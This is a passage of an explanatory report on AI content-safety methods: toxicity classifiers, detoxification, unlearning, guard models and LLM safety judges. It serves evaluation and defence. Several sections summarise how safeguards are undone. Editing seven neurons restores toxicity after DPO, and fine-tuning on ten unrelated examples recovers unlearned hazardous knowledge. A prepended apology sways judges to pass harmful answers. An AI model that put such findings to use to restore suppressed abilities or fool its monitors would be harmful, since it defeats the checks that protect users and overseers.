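*Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) looked for the same relationship in 11 groups of coordinated accounts. The correlation between a group's toxicity and its number of misleading posts was 0.32 and not statistically significant. With only 11 groups, a correlation must exceed about 0.6 to be significant, so this is weak evidence of no relationship. The individual groups are more informative. The most toxic group had no misleading posts, while a group with five was less toxic than ordinary users, so a toxicity filter would have focused on the wrong accounts.

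Both studies concern posts by people. Toxicity scores are unlikely to do any better with chatbots, whose true and false answers sound alike.

### Training on implicit examples

Collections such as ToxiGen and Latent Hatred are meant to help classifiers learn from politely worded harmful comments as well as rude ones. Social Bias Frames, a 2020 project by Maarten Sap and colleagues, goes further by having people write down what a post implies about a group. For example, they might write "women are naturally caring" for a post advising a niece to become a nurse. A classifier trained on such statements might recognize the generalization behind the advice.

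Training a classifier on generated statements helps to some extent, even with tweets that people wrote. In tests by Wen and colleagues, the classifier trained on ToxiGen missed 42.1% of the tweets in Latent Hatred, compared with 72.9% for Perspective. But the ToxiGen classifier still missed three quarters of GPT-3.5's replies.

Wen and colleagues then trained a classifier on 4,000 toxic replies from language models, along with an older collection of conversations. It caught 82.3% of GPT-3.5's toxic replies, compared with 24.9% for the classifier trained on ToxiGen. The test conditions were favorable, because some of the training replies also came from GPT-3.5. The figure is recall, so it doesn't measure how many harmless replies the new classifier would flag. Still, the improvement shows that missing training examples caused many of the earlier failures, which supports the first three premises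 of the argument and suggests adding such examples as a remedy.

The remedy should also work fairly well for hazardous instructions, since they have recognizable subjects and usually a recognizable form. *Representation Noising* (2024) found Perspective and OpenAI's service unsuitable for judging harmful answers and used a new classifier trained on 330,000 questions and answers from the *BeaverTails* project. Even a few examples can help a model that has already been trained on a lot of text. Llama Guard was trained on about 10,500 labeled answers, and only about 170 of them concerned weapons, but it scored 0.716 on weapons, compared with 0.048 for Perspective. Dual-use requests, such as the one about mixing cleaning products, would remain difficult.

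With false claims, however, a classifier can learn from training examples that antibiotics don't cure colds, but this won't help it judge the claim that cold milk is good for a bleeding esophagus. It might instead learn which subjects attract falsehoods, but then it would also flag corrections, since they use the same words. Some facts also change after training, so a classifier that has learned every registration deadline for one election will have to learn new ones for the next.

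## What detoxification changes and what it leaves in the model

Developers also use toxicity scores to detoxify language models, which means making them produce fewer high-scoring outputs. Gehman and colleagues distinguished methods that train the model further on chosen text from methods that leave its weights alone and change how the software selects each word. Other methods rewrite finished sentences, train on pairs of better and worse answers, or alter signals inside the network. Researchers judge nearly all of these methods by whether they lower toxicity scores, so a model that stops swearing but still recommends antibiotics for colds counts as detoxified.

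### Three interventions on one model

In 2021 Welbl and colleagues tested three methods, separately and together, on a DeepMind model with 1.4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It had learned from C4, a collection of web pages that its makers had already filtered with a list of rude words. The methods work at different stages:

- To filter the training text, the team scored the pages with Perspective, dropped those above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. The loosest threshold, 0.2, kept 85% of the pages, and the strictest, 0.05, kept 22%.
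- To filter the output, they generated up to four continuations, scored them with a separate classifier and kept the first one below 0.01. If none qualified, they kept the one with the lowest score.
- To steer the model, they used a small classifier that reads its internal state. As the model wrote, the software nudged this state toward lower predicted toxicity while keeping the predictions close to the original ones.

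The table gives the probability of at least one toxic text in 25 attempts, according to Perspective:

| Version of the model | After toxic prompts | After non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Steering | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Strictest training filter and output filter | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| All three | 0.08 | 0.01 |

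Detoxification lowered both Perspective's toxicity scores and people's average ratings, but it also made high scores much less reliable. Welbl and colleagues write in a summary on DeepMind's website that, as the interventions got stronger, texts scoring above 0.75 kept an average score of around 0.85, while people's average rating of them dropped nearly to zero. Most of the remaining "toxic" texts were false positives. Among outputs scoring above 0.5 from the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Lowering scores further might mostly have removed harmless sentences about gay people.

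The training filter also made the model worse at predicting text. The usual measure of this is loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the words that actually come next. For a text of n tokens:

Loss = −(1/n) × [log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

With the strictest filter, the model's loss was about the same as that of an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Loss rose by 7% on the least toxic pages and by 34% on the most toxic ones. The filter is more or less meant to raise loss on toxic pages, but it also raised loss on harmless text about particular groups. The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors equally well (a loss of 3.414 and 3.412), but the filtered model did worse on the sentences about women. Among the ethnic groups tested, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans. They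 also worsened more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in White-aligned English. Users might not have noticed any of this, because raters found little change in how grammatical or coherent the model's writing was.

Average loss can also hide a bias. Welbl and colleagues proved that an output filter with a minimum acceptance rate of ε never raises the loss by more than −(ln ε)/n per token, where n is the number of tokens in the text. If the filter always accepts at least a tenth of the texts and each has 100 tokens, the increase is at most 0.023. This limit applies whatever the filter rejects, so a filter that flags every text mentioning a female actor could nearly stop a model from writing about these women without raising its loss enough to cause alarm.

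The training filter does little about polite stereotypes. If the advice that women are naturally suited to nursing scored 0.12, it would fall below the threshold of 0.2 and stay in the training data. The strictest threshold would remove it, but would also remove 78% of the collection. Choosing a better score helps only a little. When Mehrabi and colleagues filtered COMeT's training data by how it portrayed groups, human raters saw only a small gain in neutrality.

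### Steering with an expert and an anti-expert

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, steered a model by combining its predictions with those of two others. The expert was a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on about 1.4 million online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. The anti-expert learned from about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic. If P, P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities that the base model, the expert and the anti-expert give to a possible next word x, the new probability is:

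P̃(x) ∝ P(x) × [P⁺(x) / P⁻(x)]^α

The symbol ∝ means the software rescales the results to add up to 1. The number α sets the strength of the steering, and Liu and colleagues set it to 2. A word becomes more likely if the expert gives it a higher probability than the anti-expert does.

Suppose the text so far is "My niece loves science, but she should study", and only three words can follow. The probabilities here are invented:

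| Next word | Base model | Expert | Anti-expert | (Expert / anti-expert)² | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nursing | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4 | 62.5% |
| engineering | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 4 | 37.5% |
| a swear word | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.006 | 0.04% |

The steering has nearly eliminated the swear word and redistributed its probability to other words, but "nursing" is still more likely than "engineering" by the same ratio of five to three.

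This happens because the expert and the anti-expert in the example make the same predictions about careers. If people who write rude comments also hold stronger views about women's work, the anti-expert might give "nursing" a probability of 0.36 and "engineering" 0.12. The same formula would then favor "engineering" by almost two to one. Liu and colleagues rely on subtle signals of this kind. In their illustration, a woman rejects a man's advance and the sentence continues "he grabbed". The anti-expert gives more weight to "her" than to "his", so steering makes the violent continuation less likely, although neither word is offensive. A method aimed at rudeness can therefore reduce some other harms, but only those that tend to appear alongside rudeness in the comments.

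On 10,000 non-toxic prompts, DExperts cut the probability that GPT-2 would produce at least one toxic text in 25 attempts from 0.52 to 0.13, with some loss of fluency. It also worked on a version of GPT-3 whose weights the team could not see. About 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training were enough for a substantial reduction, so a developer could build an anti-expert for another kind of harm with little data and training time. But an anti-expert for false medical claims would face the same difficulty as a classifier, because corrections use many of the same words as the claims.

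A plain instruction can also steer a model. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, repeatedly told a model with 7 billion parameters to make its text less toxic. Toxicity fell and then leveled off, on average within six rounds. When the team inserted an instruction to be immoral at rounds 2, 5 and 8, an internal measure of toxicity jumped immediately, despite the earlier moral instructions. Those earlier instructions had changed the model's behavior at the time without removing its ability to do the opposite.

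### A polite rewrite of a sexist remark

Some detoxification tools rewrite text without changing the model that produced it. ParaDetox, a dataset that Varvara Logacheva and colleagues published in 2022, pairs toxic sentences with civil versions written by people. According to *MultiParaDetox* (2024), models fine-tuned on such pairs did better in both human and automatic evaluations than earlier systems, most of which had been trained on unpaired toxic and non-toxic texts.

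*Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024) extends the method to languages including German, Hindi and Arabic. A good rewrite has to be non-toxic, keep as much of the content as possible and read as fluently as the original. The task covers only vulgar or profane language. The underlying message may itself be toxic, although the collection is meant to exclude deep insults and hatred of groups.

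These rules work well for a customer who swears about a late parcel. Applied to a rude version of the advice about the niece, they might produce this:

| | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | "Engineering? Don't be a damn fool. Women are naturally suited to caring work, so send her to nursing school." |
| Rewrite | "I'd think twice about engineering. Women are naturally suited to caring work, so nursing school might be a better choice." |

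The rewrite meets all three requirements. It should get a much lower toxicity score, but it repeats the claim about women word for word. An annotator who removed the claim would have broken the rule about keeping the content. The polite version may also be more persuasive than the original.

ParaDetox also includes toxic sentences that its annotators could not detoxify, presumably because the message itself was offensive, not just the wording. *DetoxLLM* (2024) describes a system that tries to rewrite even these sentences and uses a second model to warn users when the meaning has changed. The warning is useful to someone who wants to say the same thing more politely. But if the original sentence expresses a stereotype, the rewrite should change its meaning, and the system would report that change as a problem.

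### What preference training leaves behind

Preference training changes a model's weights, so one might expect it to remove toxicity more thoroughly. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a popular form of it. Each training example has a prompt, a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋. If π is the model in training and π₀ is the original, the training tries to reduce this quantity:

−log σ(β × [log(π(y₊) / π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋) / π₀(y₋))])

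The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behavior. The quantity gets smaller as the model makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely than the original model did.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined what DPO does inside GPT-2 medium. Each layer of the model contains thousands of neurons. An active neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, called its value vector, to the model's internal state, which makes some words more likely. To find the vectors that promote toxic words, the team trained a simple classifier, or probe, to recognize toxic comments from the internal state, then looked for value vectors pointing in nearly the same direction as the probe. One of these vectors promoted swear words, and another promoted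 "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

Researchers trained a language model on pairs of continuations, one ordinary and one toxic, to make it prefer the ordinary one. About 6,000 of the 24,576 pairs they had prepared were enough. On prompts chosen to provoke extreme toxicity, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the vectors that promote toxic text when activated barely changed. Many tiny changes elsewhere in the network had shifted its internal state so that it no longer activated them.

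Lee and colleagues reversed the detoxification to confirm that the model had kept its ability to produce toxic text. Every neuron also has a key vector, which determines when it becomes active. They took the seven neurons most closely aligned with the probe and multiplied their key vectors by ten. Average toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before the training, with no loss of fluency. A change to seven neurons is very unlikely to have restored an ability that the training had deleted.

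A later study kept this conclusion but revised the explanation. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, examined four models, including GPT-2 medium and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Lee was one of the researchers on this study too. The team took each model before DPO and set its most toxic neurons, 256 of them, to the activity they would have afterward. If quieting these neurons were the main effect of DPO, this change alone should have produced most of the improvement. In Llama, it lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.488, while full DPO lowered it to 0.241:

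(0.496 − 0.488) / (0.496 − 0.241) ≈ 3%

The share was between 2.5% and 24% in the four models. The rest came from small shifts spread over all the neurons in these layers. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved away from toxicity and the others moved toward it, leaving a net reduction. Yang and colleagues describe the harmful abilities as "merely thinly masked" and suggest that a small disturbance almost anywhere in the network could bring them back. They did not test this by disturbing the network at random, but it fits research they cite in which removing 3% of a model's parameters undid its safety training.

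Both studies trained models on pairs that differ in toxicity, so neither would have taught a model anything about antibiotics. Companies use much broader comparisons, where raters can also reward correct answers. Even so, Hofmann and colleagues found that human feedback improved models' statements about African Americans but barely changed the models' associations with African American English. Training that leaves swear words in the model is unlikely to remove a stereotype that raters can't see.

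### Editing attention heads

An attention head is a model component that draws information from earlier words at each position in a text. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to find the heads responsible for toxicity and change only those. Earlier work chose the heads whose signals best predicted whether a text was toxic, but a head can predict toxicity without helping to cause it.

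Wang and colleagues instead estimate a probability of necessity and sufficiency. If Z is a feature of a head and Y is whether the text is toxic, this is the chance that both of these are true:

- With the feature present, the text would be toxic.
- With the feature absent, the text would not be toxic.

Nobody can observe both cases for the same text, so the method estimates a lower bound from examples. It also tries to correct for topic and style, which affect many heads at once. The team ranks the heads, picks between 5 and 36 of them depending on the model, and computes the average difference v between each head's signals for non-toxic and toxic versions of the same sentences. As the model writes, the software then changes each chosen head's signal z:

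z → z + α × s × v

Here s is the usual spread of the head's signals and α is the strength.

CausalDetox lowered Llama 3 8B's average Detoxify score from 0.475 to 0.364 on ParaDetox and from 0.250 to 0.183 on sentences derived from ToxiGen. The older method of choosing attention heads lowered the scores to 0.379 and 0.208. Two people also rated samples of 60 outputs without knowing which method had produced them. Average toxicity in their ratings was 0.240 for the original model, 0.203 for the older method and 0.184 for CausalDetox. The gap between the two methods amounts to about one text in 60, so the ratings are weak evidence that CausalDetox's way of choosing heads is better.

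A low toxicity score can be misleading, because very strong steering can make a model's output incoherent, and incoherent text is rarely toxic. When the team applied the usual steering strength to 18 heads in a Mistral model instead of 5, its toxicity score fell to 0.046, but its fluency rating also fell, to 0.30 out of 2, where 0 means gibberish.

The published examples differ in how much the editing changes the content. In one, the original model generates the claim that women should be submissive to their husbands because it is their natural role. The edited model generates text calling this an outdated notion and recommending mutual respect, so the editing replaced the claim as well as the tone. In another, "You are such a piece of trash, nobody likes you" becomes a remark that the person is behaving poorly and pushing people away. The insult is gone, but the person still learns that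 people dislike them. Three hand-picked examples can't establish which result is more common.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the chosen heads, which they describe as permanently unlearning toxicity. This lowered Llama's score on the ToxiGen sentences from 0.250 to 0.220 without any steering. But the fine-tuning ties the heads' signals more closely to toxicity, which is closer to isolating the concept in a few places where software can suppress it than to deleting it. Wang and colleagues warn that implicit bias and subtler harms may persist.

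### A moral direction, graded for rudeness

An early project, *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021), looked beyond tone for a "moral direction" in BERT, a Google language model from 2018. The researchers put actions such as stealing, lying, loving and helping into questions like "Should I lie?" and recorded BERT's representation of each one, a long list of numbers. They then used a standard statistical technique to find the single direction along which these lists varied most. Acts that people approve of lay toward one end, and acts they condemn toward the other.

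An action's position along this line is its moral score, from −1 to 1. Killing people scored −1.0 and killing time scored 0.4, so the score depends on more than the verb. The scores correlated strongly with people's answers, at 0.78 for 29 students and 0.79 for 234 people online. Some scores were odd. Eating meat scored −0.6, nearly as bad as eating humans at −0.7, although the people online overwhelmingly approved of eating meat. Helping old people scored only 0.1.

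Schramowski and colleagues then used the moral score to guide GPT-2. Before the model added a word, the software scored the sentence with each candidate word included and removed candidates that scored below a threshold. The researchers expected a threshold of 0 to exclude everything negative, "such as lies and misinformation". They tested the method on RealToxicityPrompts, using Perspective to measure toxicity. With a threshold of 0, the probability of a toxic output after toxic prompts fell from 0.87 to 0.31, and a stricter threshold reduced it to 0.29.

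That was better than the earlier methods in the comparison, but the test couldn't detect whether the model told fewer lies. There is reason to doubt that it did, because the moral direction comes from judgments about acts, and "Antibiotics will cure your cold" describes something helpful. A score that rates helping people highly might well rate this sentence highly too. Rejecting it would require information that the claim is false, as well as that lying is wrong.

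### Toxic training text can help

If preference training only bypasses toxicity, it may be useful for a model to represent toxicity clearly, so that later methods can find it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by adding posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to the relatively clean pages of C4. They trained models with about a billion parameters on mixtures that were 0% to 25% 4chan text. They kept the amount of clean text the same, so a shortage of it couldn't explain the results.

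Before detoxification, the models with more 4chan text were generally ruder. Afterward, the one with 10% did better than the one with none. These are average toxicity scores out of 100 on prompts from ToxiGen:

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering of attention heads | 36.3 | 16.3 |
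| Strong steering of attention heads | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Li and colleagues attribute this to entanglement. A network has fewer dimensions than features to represent, so features have to share dimensions. If the training text contains little toxicity, the model may represent toxicity in nearly the same direction as an unrelated feature, and suppressing one then disturbs the other. In a toy network, they measured a feature's entanglement as the largest overlap between its direction and that of any other feature. This overlap fell for a rare feature as they added more training examples of it.

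In the larger models, probes detected toxicity somewhat more accurately after training on 4chan. Weak steering harmed prediction little in either model. Strong steering lowered the toxicity score to 2.6 in the model with 10% 4chan text, but raised its loss to 3.23, compared with 2.88 in the clean model. The benefit from steering began to shrink when 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data. The best proportion may be different in a large commercial model, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find it by experiment.

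The study measured success with Perspective. The instruction in the second row also told the model to avoid "perpetuating stereotypes or misinformation", but the reported scores can't show whether the model did so.

### Taking out hazardous knowledge

Some methods do target what a model knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed pretraining text containing biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, regardless of its tone. They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models trained on the filtered data did poorly on questions about this material and showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

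The filtered models also resisted attempts to put the knowledge back. When the team fine-tuned them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, they withstood it more than ten times better than models that had received existing safeguards after training. In GPT-2 medium, by contrast, changes to seven neurons brought the toxicity back. An attacker has to supply any knowledge the model lacks, but can restore suppressed behavior just by removing whatever suppresses it.

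A serious limit of filtering is that the models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt. A chatbot that can search the web might therefore find and use a document that its developer excluded from training. Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so it can't help with a model that already exists.

Unlearning is meant for existing models. The WMDP benchmark paper introduced a method that scrambles a model's internal signals when it processes hazardous text and leaves them alone for ordinary text. In a model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy on the benchmark's biology questions fell from about 64% to 31%, not far above chance. Accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell by only about a point.

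But a model can score poorly on questions and still have the knowledge. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) recovered most of the hazardous abilities of an unlearned model by fine-tuning it on ten examples unrelated to the hazardous subjects. Those examples couldn't have taught the model biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. This form of unlearning had much the same weakness as DPO.

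### Recognizing a myth requires knowing it

Filtering works for a rare laboratory procedure partly because a chatbot can refuse requests for the procedure without having learned its details. Most users never need those details, although some researchers in medicine and biodefense do.

Myths and stereotypes are different. Suppose a user writes, "My mother says antibiotics will clear up my cold. Is she right?" A good chatbot would say that she isn't and explain why people think so. To do that, it has to represent the claim as false and connect it with the mother's remark. A model that had never encountered the myth might still work out the answer from facts about viruses, but it would be worse at spotting the myth when a user only hints at it. The same goes for the advice about nursing. A teacher may want help explaining a stereotype to a class, and a guard model has to recognize one to label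 it.

Experiments on toxicity support this point. When Welbl and colleagues applied their strictest filter to the training data, the F1 score of a toxicity classifier that read the model's internal state fell from 0.78 to 0.73. Li and colleagues found that detection improved as they added 4chan text. They also cite a 2023 study by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, in which filtering out toxic pages weakened both toxicity detection and performance on most kinds of question answering. None of these studies removed myths or measured whether a model could still correct them, so extending the results to false claims is an inference. It is a fairly safe one, because a myth usually has fewer telltale words than an insult.

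A developer could try to delete only the pages that assert the myth that antibiotics cure colds and keep the pages that correct it. This would probably make the model less likely to give the myth as an answer. But the model would still learn the claim from corrections such as "Antibiotics don't cure colds", even without the examples of people believing it.

Deletion also fails when a model can rebuild a falsehood from statements worth keeping. "Antibiotics cure infections" is an acceptable generalization, and "A cold is an infection" is true, but combining them carelessly leads to the conclusion that antibiotics cure colds. Similarly, the statistic that most nurses are women can lead to bad advice for a niece who likes science, but a chatbot without it couldn't answer an ordinary question about the profession. Hazardous procedures are harder to rebuild because they depend on many specific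 details that general knowledge doesn't supply.

For myths, it makes more sense to change which claim the model treats as true. Slocum and colleagues planted false facts by training models on documents consistent with them, and training on documents consistent with the truth might similarly correct a myth. But someone would have to identify each myth and prepare the documents, so any myth that nobody noticed would remain in the model.

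## Classifiers and judges that assess content instead of tone

Since 2023, developers have built classifiers that read a chatbot's answer together with the question and check the exchange against a list of harms. These tools learn from labels for content as well as rudeness, and they recognize hazardous instructions much better than Perspective does. How well they handle stereotypes and false claims is less clear, partly because some of the most widely used lists omit both.

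### One label for a question and its answer

*BeaverTails* introduced this approach in 2023 as "QA moderation", which judges a question and its answer together. Earlier systems scored each message separately for toxicity, so a teenager who wrote "My brother keeps hitting me and I want to hurt him back" might get no answer. A calm reply about whom to tell would make the exchange as a whole harmless, which the paper calls risk neutralization. Its annotators labeled a question-answer pair safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Software can apply the same test by generating several answers and keeping one that passes.

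The annotators ranked helpfulness separately from harmlessness. A detailed and accurate answer about making methamphetamine counts as helpful but extremely harmful, and a single quality rating would have mixed the two. The labels are far from certain, though, and a classifier trained on them inherits that uncertainty. The annotators agreed 82% of the time on whether a pair was safe, but only 61% of the time on which answer was less harmful. Guessing would produce agreement about half the time on either question.

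### A list of harms inside the prompt

Inan and colleagues built Llama Guard, a guard model that takes four inputs: an instruction to judge either the user's message or the chatbot's answer, a numbered list of harms with descriptions, the conversation, and the format for the verdict. In their example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer falls under criminal planning even though it contains no rude words.

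The model writes "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the numbers of any categories that apply. The probability it assigns to the first word serves as a score, so an operator can still set a threshold.

During training, the team sometimes deleted the violated category from the list in the prompt and changed the answer's label to "safe", so the model had to learn to apply the list it was given instead of a fixed idea of harm. An operator can drop a category without retraining the model, or add one by describing it and supplying a few examples.

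OpenAI's moderation service has fixed categories, which the company has expanded over time:

| Date | Categories | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | 7 | Hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, with some subcategories |
| December 2023 | 11 | Harassment, threatening harassment, intent to self-harm and instructions for self-harm |
| September 2024 | 13 | Advice on illicit acts, with a separate category for violent ones |

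OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) gives "how to shoplift" as an example of the new "illicit" category. The addition matters because the older categories mostly describe what a text expresses or depicts. The violence category, for example, covers content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury", according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). Calm instructions for hurting someone may depict none of these. If the definition was similar in 2023, this helps explain why the API caught none of the unsafe answers about physical harm in *SimpleSafetyTests*.

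The 2026 document also publishes scores for each category, measured when the model came out in 2024. They are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect:

| Category | Score |
|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.950 |
| Violence | 0.875 |
| Harassment | 0.832 |
| Hate | 0.790 |
| Illicit advice | 0.747 |
| Illicit advice involving violence | 0.725 |
| Instructions for self-harm | 0.673 |

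The three categories for advice and instructions all have scores among the five lowest of the 13. They may be harder to recognize, or they may be rarer in the test data, which also lowers this measure. OpenAI doesn't publish the baselines that would show which explanation is right. A score of about 0.7 for dangerous advice is still much better than a service that had no category for it.

None of the 13 categories covers misinformation, and a stereotype counts only if it is hateful. OpenAI trained an earlier version of the model on sentences made from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". It labeled the sentence hateful when the subject was an ethnic group and safe when the subject was an object such as a black blanket. This should help the classifier recognize hostile generalizations, but it won't help much with complimentary ones such as "Women are naturally caring".

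### A policy in plain language

Most classifiers are trained to infer a policy from thousands of examples that people have labeled according to it, without being given the policy itself. When the policy changes, developers have to collect new labels and retrain the classifier.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a guard model that takes two inputs from the operator, a policy and a text to check against it. The model writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. A video game forum might write a policy about discussions of cheating, for example, and a shopping site might write one about fake reviews. Anyone can download the model, in a larger or a smaller version, and change the policy at any time.

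In one of the company's tests, the model had to apply several policies to each text and got credit only if every verdict was right. The larger version succeeded on 46.3% of texts, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). GPT-5, a much larger general-purpose model, managed 43.2%, and a similar tool that OpenAI uses internally managed 52.2%. These figures look worse than they are. If there were five policies and the model's errors on them were independent, a success rate of 46.3% would mean that about 86% of the individual verdicts were right:

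0.857⁵ ≈ 0.463

OpenAI doesn't say how many policies there were, so the 86% is only an illustration.

Having a reasoning model read a policy is also slow and takes a lot of computing power. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs a small, fast classifier to pick out texts on those subjects, and the reasoning model examines only those. In some of its product launches, safety reasoning has still taken up to 16% of total computing power.

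The four invented answers from the beginning show what a written policy adds. The table compares how OpenAI's 13 categories and rules that an operator could write would likely classify each answer. These results come from applying the definitions, not from a test.

| Answer | OpenAI's category | A rule that would cover it | What the guard model needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult to a job applicant | Harassment | Do not insult the user. | Nothing beyond the text |
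| Nursing for the niece, because women are caring | Probably none | Do not base advice about a person on a generalization about their group. | That the advice depends on the generalization |
| Antibiotics for a cold | None | Do not make false medical claims. | That viruses cause colds and antibiotics don't work on them |
| Instructions for injuring many people | Illicit advice involving violence | Do not give usable help with serious violence. | What the instructions would produce |

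With a suitable policy, a capable guard model would probably flag all four. The antibiotics myth is so well known that the guard model's training data almost certainly contains many corrections of it. The guard model could also detect the stereotype because the chatbot states its reason, but it could not do so if the chatbot just recommended nursing without giving one.

### Six judges and 356 questions

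An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade another model's output. Its verdicts can agree well with those of human experts. While building its own guard model, the gaming platform Roblox checked GPT-4o's verdicts against expert labels. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) report in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* that GPT-4o caught 90.4% of the violations and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the acceptable texts.

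Those averages cover many kinds of content. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compares how consistently judges treat two kinds. The first is advice in regulated fields such as finance, along with automated decisions such as whether to hire somebody. For this kind, the team took 50 questions from an existing benchmark and made five variations of each by changing names, places and currencies, for 300 in total. For the second kind, which covers violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects, they used 56 questions.

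GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answered all 356 questions. Six judges then read each question with its answer: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini itself, Claude Haiku 4.5, Command A, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. Each judge answered six yes-or-no questions about the answer, including whether it was safe. The team also translated everything into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu with Google Translate and had the judges repeat the work in each language.

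The measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the judges agree no more often than chance would produce. These are the results in English, with the plain percentage of agreement for comparison:

| Question put to the judges | Advice and decisions: agreement | Advice and decisions: α | Violence and crime: agreement | Violence and crime: α |
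|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer safe? | 74% | −0.04 | 92% | 0.60 |
| Does it refuse? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Is it helpful? | 90% | 0.19 | 90% | 0.78 |
| Does it give warnings? | 82% | 0.13 | 81% | 0.52 |
| Does it explain itself? | 77% | 0.54 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Does it consider cultural cues? | 85% | 0.19 | 54% | 0.03 |

The judges agreed on the safety of advice 74% of the time, slightly less often than they would have by chance. Most of the labels were the same, so judges would often match even if they ignored the text.

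A simplified case shows how alpha can fall below zero. Suppose five judges call every answer safe and the sixth calls every answer unsafe. Ten of the 15 pairs of judges agree, so the observed disagreement is 5/15, or 33%. Two verdicts drawn at random from the whole set differ about 28% of the time. Alpha is then 1 − 0.333/0.278, or −0.2.

In the study, Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields. The other judges accepted most of it. Much of the disagreement was therefore about which advice a language model may give, and a written policy could have settled it by specifying whether a chatbot may estimate somebody's credit score.

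The judges agreed more about violence than about advice, but the comparison isn't quite fair. GPT-4o mini mostly refused the violent requests or gave standard warnings, while it almost never refused to give advice, and a refusal is easy to recognize. The higher agreement doesn't show that the judges would agree about a calm, detailed answer that helped somebody commit a crime.

Results in the other languages were similar. Alpha for safety was between −0.04 and −0.01 for advice, and between 0.42 (Telugu) and 0.61 (French) for violence. The published advice figures for French and Farsi are identical in every column, which suggests a copying error in one of them.

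Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested whether each judge gave the same verdict when the same advice was reworded. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite each answer in ten ways, such as more formally, more cautiously or with the conclusion first. Gemini's safety verdicts matched 87% of the time across translations and 78% across rewrites. Some changes in verdict may be reasonable, since a hedged recommendation to hire a candidate could be safer than an enthusiastic one, but moving the conclusion to the end should make no difference.

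### A consistent judge can be wrong

These figures don't measure accuracy, because no human experts labeled the answers. A judge that called everything safe would still be perfectly consistent. GPT-4o mini, which had written the advice itself, gave all 300 pieces the same safety label, presumably "safe", in all six languages.

When Vishnubhotla and colleagues read some of Gemini's verdicts by hand, they found errors that agreement rates can't reveal. Some answers made a prediction, such as a credit score between 700 and 750, without warning that it was a guess. In one case, Gemini labeled the Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked a warning, but labeled the English original safe. They observed that Gemini was better at detecting what an answer contained than what it left out. Such a judge could also pass answers that mislead by omission, as some of the voting answers did.

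Even a judge that matched GPT-4o's good results at Roblox would raise many false alarms on a service where violations are rare. If 10 of every 1,000 answers broke the rules, it would catch 9 of them and wrongly flag about 92 of the other 990.

### An apology changes the verdict

LLM judges respond to more than content. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 judges on answers about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexual content and child abuse. In one test, a judge compared an answer with the same answer preceded by an apology. One answer consisted of tweets claiming that aircraft spray the population with chemicals. The altered version began with an apology and a statement that a chatbot could not respond, followed by the same tweets. The two versions are equally harmful, so the judge should rate them as a tie.

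Most judges preferred the apology. The table gives the share of comparisons in which a judge called the apologetic copy safer, minus the share in which it preferred the original:

| Judge | Net preference for the apology |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 83% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67% |
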